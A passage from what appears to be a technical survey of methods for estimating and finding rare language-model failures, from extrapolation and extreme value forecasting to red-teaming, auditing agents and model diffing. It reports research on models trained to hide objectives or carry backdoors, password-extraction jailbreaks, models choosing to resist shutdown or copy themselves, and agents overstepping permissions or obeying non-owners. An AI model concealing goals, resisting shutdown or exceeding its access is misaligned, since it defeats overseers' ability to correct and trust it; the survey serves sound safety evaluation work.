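Importance sampling uses the original model and its less safe variant but nothing in between. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri build a series of intermediate models and follow the failure rate from one to the next. They call the method Logit Path Extrapolation. Logits are the scores that a model computes for every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. At each token, the intermediate model uses

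α × (original model's logits) + (1 − α) × (variant's logits),

where α = 1 is the original model and α = 0 is the variant. The researchers measure how often the intermediate models comply with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is fairly common. They plot the logarithm of that rate against α, fit a straight line to the points below 50%, and extend it to α = 1.

It is reasonable to expect a roughly straight line. If an answer depended on a single choice between two tokens, the log-odds would be exactly linear in α, and when probabilities are small, they nearly equal the odds. A real answer involves hundreds of interdependent choices, so the straight line is only an empirical finding for the cases tested.

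Extrapolating the line can also magnify sampling noise. Suppose the intermediate models comply in 40 of 100 rollouts at α = 0.6, 8 of 100 at 0.7 and 2 of 100 at 0.8. The fitted line then gives a rate of about 1 in 1,000 for the original model. If the model at 0.8 had complied once instead of twice, the estimate would be 1 in 3,700, and if it had complied three times, the estimate would be 1 in 490.

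Pernice and Aranguri tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with the 200 standard requests in HarmBench. They kept the requests that the model never complied with in 100 rollouts, and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. They then scored each estimation method by the chance that it gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen request from the group with some compliance than to one from the group with none. Logit Path Extrapolation matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts, and it beat importance sampling.

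This test measures how well a method ranks requests by risk, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would score just as well. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to finding the riskier requests, not necessarily to measuring how risky they are. The importance sampling in the comparison drew whole answers from the less safe variant, without the blending and early handover that Angell and colleagues used to steady the weights, so a tuned version might have done better.

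Pernice and Aranguri caution that the method needs a second model in which the behaviour is more common, and that the straight-line relationship may not hold in other settings. They suggest applying the method to any test with a pass or fail result, including a whole conversation or an automated search for failures. A related technique, model diff amplification, uses the difference between two models to reveal rare behaviours rather than estimate their rates.

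### Biasing a model by degrees

Sometimes no ready-made variant exists in which the event is common. Dorman and colleagues borrow a solution from statistical physics, where researchers bias the original system a little at a time. They demonstrate it on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and ask how often it writes text that is hard to read. A standard readability formula gives each text a score φ that rises with the length of its words and sentences. The biased, or tilted, distribution is

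p_λ(x) = p(x) × e^(−λφ(x)) / Z(λ),

where λ sets the direction and strength of the bias, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With λ = −0.5, a text that scores 14 becomes about 148 times more likely relative to one that scores 4.

Dorman and colleagues sample from this distribution by repeated editing, because sampling from it directly isn't practical. They take a completion, cut it at a random point and have the model rewrite everything after the cut. They keep the new text if it fits the bias better, and if it fits worse, they keep it with a probability that shrinks as the fit gets worse. After enough edits, the texts follow the tilted distribution. The researchers increase the bias in ten stages, then combine and reweight the samples from all the stages to recover the original model's probabilities. This reweighting is importance sampling with several substitute distributions,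 and it works only if neighbouring stages overlap.

With 8 million generations, Dorman and colleagues produced completions with properties that they estimate occur once in a hundred trillion samples. Ordinary sampling with about the same number of tokens produced few or no examples that rare. The estimates for the most extreme completions are rough, and some changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the number of edits.

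Many of the least readable stories sampled were highly repetitive, including one about a rhinoceros that ended by repeating the syllable "ru" over and over. The model gave such text a high probability although nothing like it appeared in the training data. Strongly biased runs often got stuck on these stories because almost any edit would make them easier to read.

Dorman and colleagues' method needs only the model's completions, not its weights, but it depends on a score that changes gradually, because a yes-or-no grade doesn't show whether the edits are getting closer to the target. For unsafe answers, they suggest biasing towards a proxy, such as the number of danger-related words. Harmful answers that contain none of those words would still be hard to find.

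Nobody can check an estimate of one in a hundred trillion by ordinary sampling, and checking even much higher probabilities takes many samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares several methods for estimating how often a model writes toxic children's stories, using 14,336 samples for each method. Its reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000 is based on about 13 toxic stories among 1,048,576 ordinary samples.

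### What the methods assume about graders and inputs

When a grader labels outputs as failures, these methods estimate how often the grader will flag an output. Even a perfect estimate therefore includes the grader's false alarms, which can far outnumber rare failures. The single-token experiments avoid this problem because a program can check the token exactly.

False alarms can be especially damaging to importance sampling. In the three-token example, an answer that turns harmless at the first of those tokens has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, about 250,000 times the weight of a harmful one. If the grader wrongly flags one such answer among the 1,000 samples, the estimate rises from one in a million to about 1 in 500. Missed failures lower the estimate. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that its grader does not recognise.

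Using less safe variants of a model also requires assuming that the failure is more common in them. This is plausible for complying with harmful requests if the variants refuse less often, but much less plausible for an obscure medical error or a response to a secret trigger, since refusing less often needn't make either more likely.

None of the methods samples its inputs from the queries that a released product would receive. Wu and Hilton, like Parulekar and Liu, use simple distributions that they can write down exactly, while the other researchers estimate rates for chosen prompts. Angell and colleagues also did not test reasoning models or long conversations. They suggest extending their method to conversations by simulating the user and multiplying the weights across turns, but the result would then depend on how realistic the simulated user was.

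A developer who wants an overall failure rate still has to average the estimates over a realistic sample of queries. The rewording experiment suggests that the sample could miss a few queries that account for most of that rate. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues address this problem.

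## Forecasting the worst case over many queries

If a few unusual queries account for most of a model's failures, a test will probably miss those queries, but the riskiest ones it does include may still give some warning. Jones and colleagues measure how fast the probability of eliciting a failure rises between, for example, the top 1% of test queries and the top 0.1%, and extend that trend to the far larger number of queries a model receives after release. Hydrologists use the same kind of mathematics, extreme value theory, to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

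### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory describes the largest of many random values, much as the central limit theorem describes their average. Suppose someone draws n values independently from one distribution, records the largest, and repeats this many times. If the distribution of these maxima, suitably rescaled, converges as n grows, its limit belongs to one of three families. Distributions with an upper bound often lead to the Weibull family. Distributions whose tails thin out slowly, such as that of personal fortunes, lead to the Fréchet family. Many familiar distributions in between, including the normal and the exponential, lead to the Gumbel family.

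The upper tail alone determines the family, so a curve that fits typical values well can still give bad forecasts of the maximum. A normal curve describes human height well up to two or three standard deviations from the mean, but it makes the tallest people in the world seem far less likely than they are. A forecast of the greatest height in a country should therefore be based mainly on the tallest people in the sample.

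In the Gumbel case, each time a threshold rises by a fixed amount, the share of the population above it falls by roughly the same factor. If 1 value in 100 is above 20 and 1 in 1,000 is above 25, then about 1 in 10,000 should be above 30.

### The Gumbel-tail method

Probabilities cannot keep rising by fixed steps, because they stop at 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score with no upper limit:

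ψ = −log(−log p),

where log is the natural logarithm. An elicitation probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has a score of −1.53, and 50% has a score of 0.37. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the method assumes that for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in n lies above the point where S(ψ) = 1/n, so the forecast score is

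ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

This formula appears in the paper by Jones and colleagues with the wrong sign in front of b. The last step converts the score ψ back into a probability using p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose 1 test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. The score rises by 0.41 between those two points, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. Each further tenfold increase in the number of queries adds another 0.41:

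| Share of queries above the threshold | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 6.5% |

The developer would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce the failure about 1.7% of the time, although no query in the test came close to that rate.

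Extreme value theory allows three families of distributions, and Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel by analogy with pretraining. Pretraining loss, an average of −log p, follows a power law in computing power. Trying more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for the worst query might fall as a power law too. In the example, it falls by a third with every tenfold increase in queries. The analogy makes a power law plausible, but only experiments can show whether real models follow one.

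### Three measures of risk after release

Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n queries. Jones and colleagues forecast it as the threshold that one query in n exceeds. Even if they knew that threshold exactly, the actual worst-query risk would depend on which queries arrived, and it would exceed the threshold about 63% of the time.

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries that routinely produce the behaviour, meaning their elicitation probability is above a chosen level, such as 50%. To forecast it, the developer finds the point where the fitted line reaches the chosen level. In the example, the line reaches 50% at about one query in 2.4 billion.

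Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure across all queries, can be high even when each query is unlikely to cause one. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is only 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast aggregate risk by simulation. They draw elicitation probabilities from the test results for ordinary queries, and from the fitted line for queries too rare to appear in the test.

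### Tests on Claude models

Jones and colleagues first tried to forecast how readily models would give out dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each topic, and the researchers removed queries that gave away the answer. They then used a model's token probabilities to calculate, without sampling, how likely it was to reply with one particular harmful sentence.

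They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries as a test and forecast the worst case among another 10,000 to 90,000. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the pretrained versions of both. For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the test scores, which assumes that −log p has a log-normal distribution.

The forecasts of worst-query risk had an average log error of 1.7, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal fit. A log error of 1 means a forecast is wrong by a factor of 10, so 1.7 means a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average (on the log scale). The method is often useful, but a developer with a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of the inaccurate ones.

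Forecasts for 10,000 deployment queries improved with larger tests. The average log error fell from 2.15 with 100 test queries to 1.29 with 1,000, while the log-normal fit barely improved. Jones and colleagues' forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of 10 in 86% of cases.

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates give false reassurance. But a forecaster who knew the one-in-n threshold exactly would underestimate the worst query 63% of the time, so the Gumbel-tail forecasts tend to be too high.

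The table compares the two methods' average log errors, including for an experiment on misaligned actions.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful keyword, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful sentence, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned answer, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned answer, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

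The gap is widest for behaviour frequency, because a moderate error in how high the tail reaches becomes a very large error in how many queries cross a given level. Averaging forecasts from many random test sets roughly halved the Gumbel-tail method's error on this measure. Much of the error therefore comes from chance in which queries enter the test set, since each forecast depends on only ten of them.

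A model can give the same information in many wordings, so Jones and colleagues also looked for key words instead of one exact sentence. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the answers that contained a key word. They kept only topics where no query in a small initial sample had an elicitation probability of 50% or more. The average log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst deployment query would be no worse than the worst test query gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of 3. When the worst elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the method forecast this correctly in 75% of cases. These results are encouraging, but 100 answers per query are too few to measure elicitation probabilities much below 1%. Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling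 for those, and stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the ten worst.

The experiment on misaligned actions varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model for a particular use. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and law. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. In one question, the choice was between resisting a temporary shutdown for updates and accepting it. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were wrong by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit.

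That average includes questions where some system prompt in the test had already made the misaligned answer the more likely one. On the remaining questions, where a developer would need a forecast, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well. They also note that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended situations.

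In all these experiments, the deployment was less than 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase, which is twice as far on a logarithmic scale as a thousandfold one. Jones and colleagues consider this only slightly more extrapolation. But when they used forecasts to decide which of two models should write queries for finding failures, they noticed that their overestimates grew as they extrapolated further. They chose the better model 63% of the time, or 79% when the choice made more than a hundredfold difference.

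### Why the forecasts are usually too high

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a revised version of their earlier paper, explain the overestimates by splitting the error of the forecast score:

forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term,

plus a remainder that is small for many distributions.

The rank term is noise from fitting a line to only a few scores, and it is usually positive. The method fits the line by assigning a rarity to each of the ten highest scores. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event, but the true rarity varies from test to test and averages about 1 in 1,780 on the logarithmic scale. For the tenth-highest score, the method assumes 1 in 100 and the average is 1 in 105. Because the top scores are on average rarer than the method assumes, the fitted line rises too steeply. Regressing rarity on score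 and then inverting the result makes the line steeper still.

In the earlier example, 1 query in 100,000 truly had an elicitation probability above 1.7%. Even if the tail were perfectly straight, the average forecast score from the ten highest of 1,000 test queries would correspond to 5.9%. Schwarzer and Niekum confirmed the size of this upward bias with a million simulated tests. The bias grows with the ratio of deployment queries to test queries, as Jones and colleagues had noticed.

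A developer can remove the average bias, but not the noise, by assigning different rarities to the scores. At the sizes Schwarzer and Niekum used in one experiment, such a correction reduced the mean squared error from the rank term by about a third. They calculate that no comparable forecast from the same ten scores could have cut that error by much more than half.

The curvature term appears when the tail bends. The forecast is too high if scores beyond the range of the test rise more slowly than the line, perhaps because they approach a ceiling, and too low if they rise faster. Fitting the line to more than ten scores reduces noise but includes more of the curve, so no single number of scores is best for every model. For tails in the Gumbel family, the curvature term shrinks relative to the rank term as the test grows, though it may still be large in tests of practical size.

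### Failure types that the test does not contain

The occupancy term can make a forecast far too low. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 100,000 will almost certainly contain at least one. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries. The line may fit those scores perfectly but still forecast a worst-query risk of 1.7%, when the real figure is 50%.

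For a kind of query that makes up a share ε of the distribution, the probability that it is missing from m test queries but present among N deployment queries is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

Forecasts can become erratic as the test grows, before they become accurate. A test of 10,000 queries would contain, on average, one that uses the trick, and the line would change sharply depending on whether there were none, one or two. A test of a million queries would contain about 100, which would probably supply all ten of the highest scores, so the line would describe the right part of the tail. If no query in the test uses the trick, fitting a more flexible curve doesn't help, because the ordinary queries may carry no information about it.

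The method may have done well on Claude because one model wrote all the queries for each chemical or biological topic from the same instructions, so they probably resembled one another more than real users' queries would. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was too low by a factor of about 60.

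Real prompts can also produce overestimates. In a separate analysis of WildChat, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast other properties of a small model's replies, including their length and how toxic a classifier rated them. The forecasts were too high on average, apparently because the tails thinned out beyond the range of the test. For reply length, increasing the test from 1,000 to 25,000 prompts did not remove the error. A developer therefore cannot assume that the method will overestimate the risk of a new kind of failure just because it did so for another.

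### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model itself to make forecasts more accurate, since a better forecasting formula won't solve the problem if ordinary queries reveal too little about rare ones. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, then adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast error.

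A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In a trial that kept the same split throughout training, the average squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure on new tasks rose from about 11% to over 50%. In their main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore drew new splits at every step and blocked any training signal that would directly raise a task's risk score.

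In one experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, received a secret password and instructions never to reveal it. Each query was an attempt to extract the password. Most queries came from four families of jailbreak templates, but about 1 in 300 was a stronger attack found by automated search. A test set of 44 queries usually contained none of these stronger attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. After training on 33 passwords, the squared forecast error on seven new passwords fell by a factor of about 60. Ordinary training against leaks reduced the error by a factor of less than six.

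Both kinds of training also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the accuracy of the forecast hardly matters for safety in this game. A version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible is a better test of whether training can make an existing risk predictable. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder version of the password game and by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts.

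In the other main experiment, an agent was trained to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding traps. Only 0.15% of the layouts contained traps, so a test of 96 layouts usually had none, while a deployment of 1,920 had about three. The risk score was the agent's expected shortfall from the best possible result. Training for predictability cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, and training the agent only to perform better cut it by a factor of 15. Adding a correction learned from the training tasks raised these factors to 52 and 26, respectively. Training for predictability also reduced the worst shortfall on new layouts to less than a third of its original size.

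A practical drawback of the method is that it needs deployment-sized sets of tasks for training. Schwarzer and Niekum expect it to be most useful when a developer must make many forecasts from small tests. They tested it only on new examples of the kinds of task used in training, so the results do not show that a model would become predictable on a type of attack left out of training.

Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have improved its score by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained version in none.

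### Changing queries and adaptive attackers

The Gumbel-tail method assumes that test and deployment queries come independently from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, though neither source would reflect later changes in what users ask. They did not test the method under such changes.

In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum drew test queries only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment queries from the others. The mean squared log error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, which means the typical error grew from a factor of about 60 to a factor of about 5,000. Training for predictability worked about as well as before, but it required examples of the deployment queries. They also proved that two distributions can be very close by standard measures of overall similarity and still differ by any amount in their tails,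 if the deployment is large enough. Overall similarity between test queries and real ones is therefore not enough to justify a forecast of the worst case.

Jones and colleagues propose that developers keep measuring elicitation probabilities on real queries after release and refit the line. This makes the forecast less dependent on the original test and could show how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk, but it would not help with a failure that is unacceptable even once.

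In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, each query was an independent attempt that did not build on the model's earlier replies. A real attacker who finds a query with an elicitation probability of 1.7% can send it repeatedly, with an even chance of success within about 41 attempts. The attacker can also reword the query, keep the changes that bring the model closer to complying, and repeat. A hundred attempts of this kind might reach a higher elicitation probability than a million independent ones, so the number of queries no longer determines the risk.

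Testers can imitate such attackers by searching for queries that cause failures. But Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others because it covers the wrong kind of input or stops short of the worst case.

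## Searching for failures

Testers can search for the inputs most likely to cause a failure instead of waiting for one to turn up in a random sample. They may use an optimisation program, a team of experts or another AI model. A good search can find a failure with thousands of times fewer tests than random sampling, but it doesn't show how often that failure will occur in use. If the search finds nothing, that is weak evidence that there are no failures unless the developer knows how good the search was at finding them.

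### Learning from weaker versions

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested agents trained to keep a simulated humanoid on its feet. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even a random test with as many episodes as the training would have had a 6.5% chance of producing no falls.

To search more efficiently, the researchers needed to know which starting positions were dangerous, but the finished agent fell so rarely that it provided almost no examples. They instead used records from earlier versions of the agent, which had fallen far more often, to train a second neural network to predict the probability of a fall given the starting position and the stage of training. They then drew a batch of random starting positions, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this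 with new batches until the agent fell.

The search took a median of 33 attempts to find a humanoid failure, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For a simulated car that had to avoid hitting walls, the medians were 5 and 1,000. The humanoid search took 76 minutes, including 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

The search can work even if the predictor badly misjudges the level of risk, because it uses only the predictor's ranking of the starting positions. But it does require weak and strong agents to fail in related ways. If a new kind of failure emerged late in training, the records would contain few examples of it, and the search might keep choosing the wrong positions. Replaying the exact positions from which earlier versions fell is not enough either, since one of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle all of those but still fell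 from others.

Guided tests can also reveal differences in reliability between models that all pass a random test. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 of which never fell in random testing. The version they chose using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

### The most likely route to an accident

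Aviation engineers have used a related method, adaptive stress testing, to look for plausible accidents. A reinforcement learning program controls the random events in a simulation, such as pilots' manoeuvres, and learns by trial and error to cause accidents. It earns a reward for causing one, and a larger reward if the events it chose were likely. If one accident requires three disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and another requires two, each with a probability of 1 in 100, the first sequence is ten times as likely, so the program earns a larger reward for it.

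*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a search for failures in a prototype of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the ACAS X team. They also compared ACAS X with the existing system, TCAS. Their results contributed to the certification case that led RTCA, an American aviation standards body, to accept ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars and used deep reinforcement learning to find failures that were more likely to occur, and to find them more efficiently.

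The probability of the most likely accident can be much lower than the probability that some accident happens, because many other sequences of events may be almost as likely. The ranking of accidents also depends on the simulator's probabilities. Aviation engineers can base these on records of real flights, but developers of language models have no equally well-tested model of what people will ask.

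### Red teams and auditing agents

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes an exercise in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with AI agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. In the eleven resulting case studies, some agents obeyed people other than their owners, and some disclosed sensitive information.

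Experts can notice problems that nobody thought to list in advance, but their time is scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* warns that unassisted people may be unable to keep up as developers produce more models. Researchers have therefore trained models to help. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to write prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour in another model. If the behaviour is very rare, such an investigator almost never succeeds, so it has little to learn from. To address this, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk from the research group Transluce, describes rewarding the investigator according to a mathematical lower bound that changes more smoothly than a pass-or-fail score.

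Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, searches for many kinds of misbehaviour. An auditor model receives a short instruction, called a seed, describing a situation to set up. It talks to the candidate model, playing the user and making up the results of any tool calls, and another model grades the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri* reports that 111 seeds, tried on 14 leading models, brought out behaviour such as deception, undermining oversight and cooperating with human misuse. Anthropic has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In 2026 it handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs to keep the tool independent of any AI company.

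*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool now included in Petri, measures one behaviour in depth. It uses one model to invent scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, runs them with the candidate model, and has a grader score each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. On 40 transcripts, the best grader's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores.

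A share measured this way is useful mainly for comparing models, not for estimating how often a model fails in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that this is because absolute scores depend on how many of the seeds could bring out a behaviour, which is largely arbitrary.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) show how much the choice of situation affects how often a failure appears. They cut real coding sessions off partway and let an auditor model continue each one for up to three exchanges. They looked for overeager actions, such as using a colleague's login details without permission or changing files when the user had only asked a question. They ran 900 audits, covering three models, three seeds and 100 sessions. A model showed the behaviour in 1% to 94% of its audits, depending mostly on the seed.

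Starting from real sessions also made the audits more realistic, which matters because models that recognise a test may behave differently. When a grader had to pick the real session from a pair, it wrongly chose the continued session 42% of the time, compared with 29% for scenarios the auditor had built from scratch.

### Amplifying the difference between two versions

Most of these searches start from a behaviour or situation that someone has already imagined. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that human-written tests cover only the risks people have thought of. Comparing a new model with an earlier version may reveal other risks. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that write their own prompts to look for differences, because a fixed set of prompts might miss rare ones.

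Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath exaggerate the differences instead. Their method, which they present in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), changes the model's next-token scores, or logits:

amplified logits = logits after training + α × (logits after training − logits before training).

Suppose the model must choose between two tokens, and training has multiplied the odds of the harmful one by 100, from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. With α = 1, amplification multiplies them by 100 again, to 1 in 100. Many such changes can add up over a whole answer.

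Aranguri and McGrath trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about a marriage. About 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful. With amplification at α = 0.3, the rate rose to 1 in 30, and the answers were still coherent. Amplification can also reveal behavior early in a training run that the model will later show without it. After 5% of one run, another small model refused a harmful request in all 50,000 rollouts, but an amplified version complied once in 25. By the end of the run, the model complied once in 100 without amplification.

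Another test used a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger. Without the trigger, the behaviour appeared in 1 in 5,000 ordinary rollouts and 1 in 50 amplified ones. This result may overstate how well the method finds backdoors, because a perfectly trained backdoor would never appear without its trigger.

Amplification does little to reveal a failure that was equally likely before and after training, because the difference in logits is then close to zero. It also makes rare behaviours look more common than they are, so Goodfire recommends it for detecting them, not for measuring how often they occur. Testers can estimate frequency with Pernice and Aranguri's extrapolation method. They still have to check whether the candidate model will produce a failure found by amplification, since the amplified version is not intended for release.

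### From a found failure to a rate

A confirmed failure shows that the model can fail, but not how often it will. The humanoid search found a failure about once in 33 attempts, roughly 3,300 times the agent's real failure rate. The failure may also depend on a situation that never arises in use. If a single failure would be catastrophic, proof that it is possible may be reason enough to delay a release. For lesser harms, the developer needs to estimate the failure rate.

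Estimating the failure rate takes more work than finding one failure, because the estimate must cover every important way of failing. Uesato and colleagues combined their predictor with importance sampling and needed 15,000 humanoid episodes to reliably estimate the rate within a factor of three, while random testing needed 510,000. This was a 34-fold reduction, compared with about 3,000-fold for finding a single fall.

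### When a search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search puts no upper bound on the failure rate by itself. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the search did not draw its queries at random from the query distribution. The developer also needs to know the search's sensitivity, d, which is the probability that it would find a flaw if there were one. Suppose the developer starts with a 20% belief that the model has a certain kind of flaw. After a search finds nothing, that probability falls to

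0.2(1 − d) / [0.2(1 − d) + 0.8].

If d is 90%, the probability falls to 2.4%, but if d is 13%, it falls only to 17.9%.

Researchers can measure a search's sensitivity by planting flaws in a model and counting how many the search finds. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues taught a model about errors in the automated scoring used to train language models. They trained it to exploit some of those errors and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. The fourth was the only team without access to the model's weights and training data.

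New copies of an AI agent can repeat the game, unlike people who already know the answer. Anthropic gave agents chat access to the model, interpretability tools for examining its internal workings, and a way to search its training data. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. If four agents worked independently, each with a 13% chance, at least one would succeed about as often, so running many agents helped less than it might seem. Anthropic also developed its agents on this game, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

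A different agent from the same project had many short conversations with models and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though people had to review a large number of transcripts. With only ten behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's sensitivity would run from 35% to 93%, even if the ten were representative.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 56 models, each with one planted behaviour out of 14, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and each trained not to confess it. An investigator agent examined each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. A developer auditing a real model would not know which of the ten guesses was right.

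With chat access alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Summaries of Petri transcripts lowered it to 30.9%, partly because the investigator relied on them instead of exploring. Both the success rate and the effect of the summaries varied by behaviour. The summaries raised the number of successes in 64 runs from 17 to 41 for models that agreed with users' mistakes, but lowered it from 60 to 37 for models that withheld information to protect animals.

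Sensitivity also depends on which model does the searching. In one of Gupta and colleagues' tests, the planted flaw was a tone that grew steadily more enthusiastic. The flawed model scored only about one point higher than the normal one on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 conducted the conversations, but about six points higher when other models did.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

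Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model to have one specific flaw changes a small, recognisable part of its internal activity, while natural flaws may be more diffuse. The training data can also reveal a planted flaw. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models with planted false beliefs often revealed them when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs. They did so because of quirks in the documents used to plant those beliefs.

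Other planted flaws may be unusually hard to find, because researchers train the models to hide them. A natural flaw might be obvious to anyone who asked the right question. In AuditBench, the investigator's average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their flaws from documents describing them. The rate was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group is more like future models.

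Researchers have not found a simple correction. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied models with planted biases in clinical tasks. An interpretability tool revealed less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their general chat ability, but it revealed more about a racial bias in models that were more accurate at the clinical task.

Frequency is another difference. Some of AuditBench's behaviours, including flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, and the investigator found them reliably just by chatting. Its success with those flaws is weak evidence that it could find one that appears once in a million queries. To measure sensitivity to rare failures, researchers would have to plant equally rare failures and confirm how rare they were. Confirming this would itself take millions of rollouts or one of the methods for estimating small probabilities.

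## Replaying past conversations with a new model

A company that runs a popular chatbot can test a new model on real queries from its records instead of invented ones. OpenAI calls its version "deployment simulation." The new model continues a random sample of past conversations, and graders count the failures. Because the sample resembles ordinary use, the count can be used to forecast how often each failure will occur after release, which is not possible with a targeted search for failures.

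### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

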